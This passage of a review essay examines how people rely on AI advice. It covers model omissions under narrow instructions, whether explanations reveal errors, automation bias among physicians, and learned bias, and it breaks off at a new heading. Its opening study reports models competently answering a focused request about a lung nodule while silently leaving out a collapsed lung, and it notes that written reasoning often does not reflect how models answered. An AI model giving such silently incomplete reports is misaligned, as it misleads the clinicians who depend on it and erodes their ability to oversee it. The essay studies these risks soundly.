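The boundary can also depend on how the user asks. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule (a small lump) and a second, dangerous finding, such as trapped air collapsing a lung. Shin gave every description to four models under each of three instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to provide "a detailed work-up of the nodule", and the strict one was to report the nodule and nothing else.

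With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o Mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. With the strict instruction, no model reported it.

Shin then gave 24 of the descriptions to three more powerful models. Under the two narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9%. GPT-5 never did, although many of its responses were empty and only nine valid pairs remained for the focused instruction. More capable models were therefore not reliably safer, and a user could not have predicted from general ability which model would report the finding.

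A model told to report only the nodule is following instructions when it omits other findings. Omissions under the focused instruction are more troubling, because a doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule has not asked the model to leave out a collapsed lung, and the omission gives her no sign that anything is wrong. In a repeat of the focused test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini completed the nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten and left out the dangerous finding in about eight out of ten. A doctor who saw only the work-ups would have counted most of these responses as successes, and her mental model of the system would have become less accurate with experience.

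The exact rates are uncertain. Two AI models judged the responses, and in the main test they read only the first 1,500 characters of each. When the judges read whole responses in the repeat, the two OpenAI models' reporting rates rose to about 20%, so some of the original "omissions" may have been mentions that came after the cutoff. The descriptions also came from templates, and no doctors took part.

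A second model could find what the first had left out. In a further test, GPT-4o Mini omitted the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same description and an instruction to look for omissions, and it caught all 24. It also raised false alarms in three of 24 descriptions that had no dangerous finding. The check worked without anyone understanding why GPT-4o Mini had left the findings out.

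### Can practical judgement manage an opaque system?

Wood and Rebera, writing mainly about soldiers, argue that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good practical judgement. This is a trained sense of what matters in a situation, and nobody could write it down as rules. They suggest that a skilled operator can get to know a system the way a handler gets to know an animal without understanding its brain, by noticing small cues to what it is about to do and when it is near its limits.

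The comparison between AI systems and animals works well for systems that fail often and visibly. In one example, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a human who checks the video sees that he has no weapon. The system's opacity does no harm here, because the human can look at the evidence. But a handler gets to know an animal by seeing it misbehave, and a user of a system that errs in 0.5% of cases will probably see no errors in the first 50. An update may then replace the system with a different one overnight. Some errors also give the user no cue that anything is wrong, as when a report described a nodule competently but left out the collapsed lung.

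Wood and Rebera partly accept this, saying that commanders should by default not use an opaque system and that nobody should deploy one without a minimal understanding of what mistakes it might make and how severe they might be. Their proposal therefore requires some knowledge of the boundary and cannot replace it. Commanders who have that knowledge can use their judgement in many ways, such as restricting a system to places and times in which its known faults are harmless.

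Their rule for when to delegate is harder to defend. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and would have the commander delegate to an opaque system only when she would otherwise run out. If she follows this rule, she should end the day with almost no judgement left, so she would be relying on the system when she is least able to notice its mistakes.

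## Whether explanations reveal an AI's errors

People who cannot predict which answers an AI system will get wrong might still catch errors by reading its explanation of each answer. Bainbridge had a similar hope when she asked for computers whose methods an operator could follow. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley likewise wants AI systems to give users the reason for each recommendation.

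Suppose a language model recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and gives its reasons. The argument that those reasons will protect the patient from a bad recommendation has four premises:

- The explanation reflects what the system did to reach its answer.
- The doctor understands it.
- Wrong answers come with visibly worse explanations than right ones.
- The doctor acts on the difference and rejects the badly explained answers.

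The argument depends only partly on the premise about what the system did. If the model writes that the patient has no allergies, the doctor can check the notes, whatever happened inside the model. She needs a true account of how it works only to predict its other answers, such as whether it will consider allergies next time. The argument depends more on the other premises, because reasons that look equally good for right and wrong answers can't help her tell which answers are right.

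### Whether explanations describe what the system did

Before language models, researchers mostly explained learned classifiers with heatmaps, which shade the parts of an image that most affected the output, or with lists of the most influential inputs. Endsley judged such methods more useful to developers than to users. A heatmap might show that a classifier relies on the mark left by a portable X-ray machine. But if the shading covers the lung, the doctor doesn't learn whether the classifier read the lung correctly.

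Language models explain their answers in sentences, which are easy to follow but may have little to do with how the model got its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on 16 models by removing steps from their written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when removed. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, 74% to 88% did on five of six tasks, but only 24% did on a set of medical questions.

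A model may be able to answer an easy question without every step in its explanation, so a step can be unnecessary without being false. But if the answer doesn't depend on a step, a reader who finds a mistake in that step learns little about whether the answer is wrong.

### Whether wrong answers come with worse explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI called Theta supplied an answer to each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came alone and some with a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT. When Theta gave no links to sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (People agreed so often with wrong answers partly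 because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Participants rated the quality of Theta's explanations almost the same for right answers (5.52 on a seven-point scale) as for wrong ones (5.51). Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask one after an answer without an explanation, compared with 27.6% after an answer with one.

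Some explanations contained a clue that the answer was wrong. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the 12 for right answers did. A contradiction was therefore a good sign of an error, but nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers didn't contain one.

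People made only limited use of contradictions in an explanation as a clue that the answer was wrong. They agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So they did only slightly better with a self-contradicting explanation than with none. The contradictions occurred in just three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so people would have this clue less often even though some answers would still be wrong.

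In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in an AI's step-by-step reasoning about moral judgements. They showed each of 800 people the AI's judgement of a scene, with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. People flagged 69.0% of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with something important missing. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. Omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced without tampering, so people were worst at noticing the flaw they were most likely to meet. The lung reports that left out a dangerous finding also had this flaw.

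These detection rates would be of little use when errors are rare. If five of 100 explanations left out something important, a reader with these rates would flag two of those five, along with about 15 of the 95 sound ones. Because most of her suspicions would be groundless, she might soon stop following them up.

People who notice a flaw in an AI's reasoning don't always know what to do about it. Participants' average agreement with the AI's verdict was 4.21 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound and 3.38 when it contained an invented detail. The drop was modest, but that may be reasonable, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and people who reject the argument may have good reasons of their own to accept the verdict.

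### Hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who mostly couldn't check an AI's answers themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

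Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either R1's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
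|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the figure in the last column false trust. They write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it compared with showing the answer alone, but in their table false trust is highest, at 47.3%, for the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that participants who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it.

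The confusion could arise because false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as the number of right answers they accept grows faster. Out of 100 answers, half of them wrong, people who saw only the answer accepted about 30 right ones and 27 wrong ones, so 47% of what they accepted was wrong. People who read a one-sided argument accepted about 37 right ones and 29 wrong ones, so 44% was wrong.

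The claim is better supported if it is about how many wrong answers people accept, but then it holds only for the one-sided argument, and by just four percentage points. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should do.

The study is too small to rank the formats. Each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily create a gap of up to 14 points between two conditions, and the largest gap in the table is 11. For the share of correct judgements, chance could create a gap of about 10 points, and the largest gap is under seven. The true margins are probably wider because each person made eight judgements. The results section reports no significance tests.

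The study suggests that none of the formats helped much. Even in the two best conditions, people misjudged about 40% of the answers, compared with the half they would have misjudged by guessing.

Giving arguments on both sides is still a reasonable idea and deserves a larger test, but one published example shows a possible weakness. R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes somebody could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but included none that R1 had actually made. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell such a list from a real objection.

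The experiment also suggests that people can't tell whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. In 83.0% of responses to the one-sided argument, participants said the argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments using only the question and R1's answer, with no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

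Participants treated a trace they found unhelpful as a warning, and accepted only 35.6% of the answers that came with one. But the warning was weak, since the reported rates imply that about 56% of those answers were wrong, compared with 45% of the answers whose traces participants found helpful.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Experts might benefit more from explanations because they know enough to spot the errors in them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer giving one diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step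 explanation of the reasoning behind a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations from the AI got 12.2 percentage points more cases right than those without AI. Those who saw a short answer did 5.0 points better and those who saw a ranked list did 2.5 points better, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but the figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 80.0% of the time with the ranked list, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the short answer. Radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the short answer. Wrong explanations also didn't make radiologists in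 the step-by-step group less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. They matched GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when the explanation was right, perhaps because they recognised the disease on the scan.

The step-by-step group also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer, while the first diagnosis on its ranked list was right in 65%. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for step-by-step explanations, but there was no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference, so it does not rule out a benefit. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so many of them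 would have scored higher by agreeing with it more.

### Explanations and live displays

The radiologists had no time limit, and the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words. A pilot or a plant operator often can't stop to read that much. For them, Endsley prefers what she calls real-time transparency, a live display of what the system detects and predicts, what its goal is, and how well it can handle the current situation. An explanation of one output helps a driver understand why the car braked, while a live display might show which lane markings the car detects, so that a driver who sees them disappear knows to take the wheel. The display can also reflect changes from learning or updates since the user last formed a mental model of the system.

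Research on such displays is fairly encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 studies, and the nine that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a meta-analysis in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people and automation working together. It also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

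Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, looked at right and wrong advice separately. They gave 131 students 25 seconds per mission to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, with a decision aid that recommended the better one 75% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller display added the aid's calculations for each vehicle and the conditions it accounted for, such as rain.

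With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, up from 86%, and made correct decisions about a second faster. But the share of wrong recommendations they rejected rose only from 72% to 73%, even though the fuller display made the aid's mistakes visible. If the aid overlooked the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the aid's graph. But students had to compare the two to find a mistake, and finding one did not prove that the recommendation was wrong, because some mistakes were harmless. Labels stating the aid's confidence brought no overall benefit.

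*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* cites evidence that too much information worsens people's performance in urgent tasks, such as taking over a partly automated car, because they need time to process it.

Designers can partly avoid this problem by explaining the system before the work begins. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that a ship-steering aid took account of the rules for avoiding collisions at sea. These students followed the aid more often than students in an earlier study had, and they steered more safely. But the earlier aid ignored those rules, so the change in advice, and not only the explanation, may account for these results.

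### When an explanation makes checking easier

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research that found explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if the explanations make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This fits most of the results above. Readers could check Theta's explanation about Brazil in seconds by dividing two numbers it contained. Most of Theta's other wrong explanations could not be tested without outside knowledge, so people judged them by how convincing they sounded.

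In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could easily check the verdict by opening the two documents it was based on, which were available on the same screen. Some people also read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the rest read neither.

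Participants used the wrong verdicts 39.5%, 32.1% and 35.5% of the time respectively, differences that could be due to chance. Explanations did reduce checking. Of the people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. People with explanations may have done no worse because nearly everyone still opened at least one document for each claim, and some used the explanation to see whether the AI had misread the document. Participants could also do more research without penalty, whereas a busy doctor may not have that option.

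An explanation helps most when it directs the user to something she can check herself with less effort than working out the answer. A doctor can check the model's statement that a patient has no allergies by looking in the notes. But if the model states that the overall picture suggests bacterial pneumonia, she can check this only if she can read the X-ray well enough to have made the diagnosis herself. Otherwise, the statement may make her more confident without giving her any way to find out whether it is true.

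Even a checkable explanation can leave out relevant possibilities. If an explanation for a diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't mention a blood clot in the lung, every statement in it may be accurate, but the doctor will have to think of the clot herself.

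## Biased advice and the loss of independent judgement

When an AI suggests pneumonia, a doctor may find it harder to think of a blood clot, because she no longer starts without a diagnosis in mind. Endsley's fourth irony includes this effect, but it combines two different things that people call bias.

Bias can mean the system's own systematic error or the shift in a person's judgement towards whatever the system recommends. Developers can measure the system's error without involving doctors, by running it on cases with known answers. To measure the shift in judgement, researchers have to compare what people decide with and without the advice.

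*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an audit of a commercial algorithm for choosing patients who needed extra care. The algorithm used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm overlooked many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias was entirely in the algorithm and would have existed even if every doctor had ignored its advice.

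A system can also induce bias without being biased itself. If its errors are random, each one will still slightly sway a doctor who leans towards its advice. More harm is likely when the system is biased and the doctor also leans towards its advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes a study of responses to mental health emergencies in which an algorithm's biased recommendations strongly influenced experts and non-experts alike, while people without the recommendations showed no bias. Doctors working independently tend to make different mistakes, so a colleague's second opinion often catches them. If they all lean towards the same system, they will tend to make the same mistakes on the same patients, and a second opinion is less likely to catch them.

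### How advice changes what a person looks for

Suppose a system suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia for a breathless patient. The doctor anchors on pneumonia and then looks for evidence that fits, a habit called confirmation bias. She finds chest pain and a slight fever, which seem to support pneumonia, although a clot in the lung can cause both. She doesn't check the patient's legs for swelling, which might have suggested a clot, because the advice gave her no reason to. Her checks make her more confident in the diagnosis, even though she hasn't tested it against the alternative.

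*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured the anchoring. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside each one. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. A pathologist who first said 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would end up near 30%. When the experts had only ten seconds, as they did for half of the images, the two weights were almost equal.

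Moving halfway towards advice can be sensible, because the average of two equally good estimates with unrelated errors is usually better than either. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice from other people. But the pathologists could only partly tell when to ignore the AI. When its estimate was worse than their own, they still moved towards it, though not as far.

The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. Nobody repeated the task without AI, and a pathologist who looks at an image again may correct her first estimate on her own. That would bring her closer to the truth, and so closer to the estimate of any AI that is often nearly right, even if she ignored it.

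Sánchez describes an attempt to observe what people fail to look for, which is harder. The study tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were wrong. The images were the same in both conditions, so the missing prompt seems to have made the readers less likely to find the cancer. Skitka's students similarly overlooked events that their aid did not flag. The mammogram study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in ordinary screening.

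People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. A senior colleague's confident first guess may therefore do as much harm as a machine's, at least for a single patient.

### What an independent check is worth

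Suppose an AI gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is wrong in ten. A doctor who forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's answer would get 80% of those ten right, so both would be wrong in only two cases. If seeing the AI's answer first cuts her accuracy on those ten cases to 45%, both would be wrong in an average of 5.5 cases, even though the AI's accuracy and her medical knowledge are unchanged.

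The share of cases in which both are wrong is the AI's error rate multiplied by the doctor's error rate *on the cases the AI gets wrong*. Here it rises from 10% × 20%, or 2%, to 10% × 55%, or 5.5%. A hospital that uses the doctor's overall error rate instead is assuming that her errors are independent of the AI's. This may be false even before she sees any advice, because a blurred X-ray is hard for both of them. If she would get only 60% of the ten cases the AI gets wrong right on her own, both would be wrong in four cases even without anchoring.

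Independent opinions are useful because they produce disagreements, although a disagreement doesn't show who is right. Suppose the doctor would also get 20% of the other 90 cases wrong on her own. She would disagree with the AI in 26 cases, and the AI would be right in 18 of them. Someone has to settle all 26 with another test or a third opinion, which takes time. But if she sees the AI's answer first and adopts it, some of its errors no longer produce a disagreement, so nobody knows that those patients need another test.

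### Experiments on physicians

In the best-known experiment on biased medical advice, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Sánchez recounts that each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

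Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. However, the suggestions didn't come from a real AI, they were wrong much more often than those of systems in clinical use, and the radiologists knew that no patient would be affected. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

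Later experiments used real language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional sources. One group received error-free recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

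Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The score covered the possible diagnoses a physician listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The physicians who marked the answers did not know which group each answer came from.

The gap of 11.6 percentage points is an average over all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, the gap in the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes physicians who never saw the errors.

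The trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without advice, because the control group had good advice rather than none. If they would have scored 75% alone, most of the gap comes from the benefit of good advice, and the flawed advice lowered their scores very little. If they would have scored 85% alone, the whole gap comes from the harm done by the flawed advice. The radiologists' figures are ambiguous in the same way, since they compare right suggestions with wrong ones.

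The trial is also weak evidence about training. Twenty hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It may have made them less vulnerable, but the trial could not test this because every participant was trained. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a further cue could help similar physicians.

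Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, did record what physicians thought before they saw any advice. In their study, 28 physicians in a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease alone. They answered again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

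The list helped the less experienced physicians. On their own, recently trained doctors and doctors from other specialties did significantly worse than the blood specialists, but the difference was no longer significant after they had seen the list. The specialists did not improve significantly, and the model's reasoning added no significant benefit for anyone.

The results for wrong lists are harder to interpret. When the list did not contain the right diagnosis, the odds that a physician failed to improve were about 46 times higher. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model misled physicians. But their measure counts answers that stayed the same as well as answers that got worse. A list without the right diagnosis will seldom improve an answer, so the odds would be high even if the list misled no one. The figure of 46 is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from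 about 6 to 5,868.

The physicians gave these wrong lists poor ratings, but they rated each list only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show whether anyone noticed the problem in time.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right judgement

Rosbach and colleagues counted such cases in the pathology experiment. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for one type of DNA test, so the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true value. The 28 experts made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

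Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, meaning that the AI spoiled 38 of 560 judgements. But participants changed their minds in the AI's favour in 67 cases, so those 38 mistakes were 57% of the switches.

Neither shows how easily wrong advice misleads an expert. Measuring that means counting only the cases in which the expert would have been right alone and the AI was wrong, because only then can wrong advice overturn a right judgement. Of the ten cases the AI got wrong, the doctor in the example above would have got eight right alone, but got only 4.5 right after seeing the AI's answers. If the whole difference comes from right judgements overturned by wrong advice, that advice overturned 3.5 of the eight.

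| Question | Overturned judgements | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does this happen across all cases? | 3.5 | 100 cases | 3.5% |
| How often does it happen when the AI is wrong? | 3.5 | 10 AI errors | 35% |
| How often does wrong advice overturn a right judgement? | 3.5 | 8 right judgements | 44% |

A doctor who abandons 44% of her correct judgements when the AI contradicts them can have an "automation bias rate" of 3.5%. If the AI improved until it was wrong in only 1% of cases, the rate would fall to 0.35%, though she would be just as easy to mislead.

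An automation bias rate measured across all cases depends on how often the AI errs as well as on how people respond, which matters when comparing studies. Two studies can both report 7%, one because sceptical doctors used a poor system and the other because trusting doctors used a good one. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias is fairly robust across settings because their 7% lies within the range of 6% to 11% found in earlier medical research, but similar rates could come from different levels of trust in the AI.

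Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors would get 20% of such cases wrong on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%, not 46%.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24% one week might well estimate 27% two weeks later, which is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one if the cutoff lies between the two. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

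The AI's overall effect also depends on the measure. Of the 67 switches, nine more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But the average error in the experts' estimates fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the ten-second limit. An estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross to the wrong side of the line. If the true figure is 24%, for example, 26% is a better estimate than 15% but gives the wrong answer about the test.

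### Whether the bias remains after the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute tested whether people keep making a biased AI's errors after its recommendations stop, when anchoring on a particular recommendation should no longer affect them. Participants looked at grids of dark and light squares that represented tissue samples, and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark squares than light ones was positive. A simulated AI labelled every sample correctly except those with 40% dark squares and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong.

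In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI got 35% of these samples wrong, while those without it got 6% wrong. After the AI was switched off, the people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others. Both groups also saw some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. The people who had used the AI classified these in the direction of its bias slightly more often than the other group did, although the AI had never labelled such a sample.

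Doing the task alone first did not better protect people from biased advice, as Vicente and Matute had expected it would. In another experiment, people who started without AI got 7% of the critical samples wrong, then 37% when the AI began to advise them. People who started with the AI got 37% wrong with it and 33% wrong after it was removed. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed the AI made mistakes.

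The bias may have persisted because people stopped looking closely at the samples while the AI was on and were slow to start again. Or they may have learned a slightly different rule from its labels, which would explain the results for the evenly divided samples. Vicente and Matute write that the influence is long-term. Their results show that the bias can outlast the advice, but the unassisted phase was part of the same short session, so they don't show that it lasts until the next day. A practising doctor would also sometimes learn the true diagnosis later, which could correct an error she had picked up from an AI.

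*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found a similar effect with a different task. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether their average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad and half were happy, but an earlier group had called 53% of them sad. An AI trained on that group's answers exaggerated the bias and called 65% sad.

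New participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs about a third of the time. Their first answers changed too. They called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad before they worked with the AI, an average of 56.3% while they worked with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they can't have been anchoring on it and seem instead to have learned its bias.

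Participants who worked with other people's answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased. This may be partly because those answers were less biased than the AI's. But the label also had an effect, since participants' bias grew by less when Glickman and Sharot told them that the AI's answers came from a person. This is slightly inconsistent with the finding that physicians were equally vulnerable to wrong advice from a human and from an AI, though the tasks were very different.

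In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute repeated their experiment with the same invented disease and again found that people made the AI's errors after it was switched off. In one experiment, people who had read no warning about AI errors got about 28% of the critical samples wrong once they were working without the AI, compared with about 14% for those who had read a general warning. In another experiment, with 243 people, even those who had read the warning made more errors overall than people who had never had the AI's help.

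In an experiment with students, a warning that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong reduced errors in the second half of the assisted phase, but the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. Students who were given no information about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they made the most errors on the samples it got wrong.

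These replications come from the same researchers and use the same artificial task, so they make the effect more credible but don't show that it occurs at work. The closest clinical evidence concerns lost vigilance rather than a learned bias. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced colonoscopy doctors in Poland before and after their centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths. In procedures without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. They may have come to depend on the prompts, but the study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

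### When advice corrects a person's own bias

The same mechanism means that good advice can correct biases people already have. A doctor who tends to overlook blood clots will do better if a system suggests a clot when the patient has one, because she will then start from that diagnosis. Glickman and Sharot report that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI.

Across all 100 cases in the example, advice can still help the doctor. Alone, she gets 80 right. Suppose that with advice she accepts the AI's answer in all 90 cases where it is right, and still gets 4.5 of the other ten right. She then gets 94.5 right, which is better than she or the AI would do alone, even though she has become much worse at catching its errors. Researchers who test only the ten wrong recommendations will therefore find harm and miss the large benefit across all 100 cases.

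The gain disappears if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose the AI is wrong in *w* of the 100 cases, and the doctor accepts all of its right answers and gets 45% of its wrong ones right. She gets 100 − 0.55*w* cases right, which is more than 80 as long as *w* is below about 36. Most of the experiments on wrong advice are near or above that level. Errors were planted in half of the cases in the trial of trained physicians and in 30% of the main test set in the mammogram experiment. These experiments were designed to study how people respond to errors, and they are a poor guide to whether a hospital should use a system that is usually right.

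Large clinical trials suggest that good AI advice can help doctors. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which AI prompts raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

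MASAI also partly tests whether radiologists stop finding the cancers that an AI misses. Many of those cancers would be diagnosed before the woman's next screening, so if AI support made radiologists miss many more of them, the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings should rise. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not mark them, as in the eye-tracking experiment, but any such losses were probably small or offset by the extra cancers that the AI helped them find.

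## Trust, reliance and calibration: what they mean and how they are measured

Skitka's students underestimated how accurate their aid was, yet they usually followed it even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be right. A researcher who had asked only whether they trusted the aid might have predicted that they would ignore it. Studying how people use AI advice therefore requires distinguishing reliability, trust and reliance. Reliability is how often a system is right on a given kind of case. Trust is a person's belief about how far she can depend on the system. Reliance is whether she follows its advice.

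### Why trust and reliance differ

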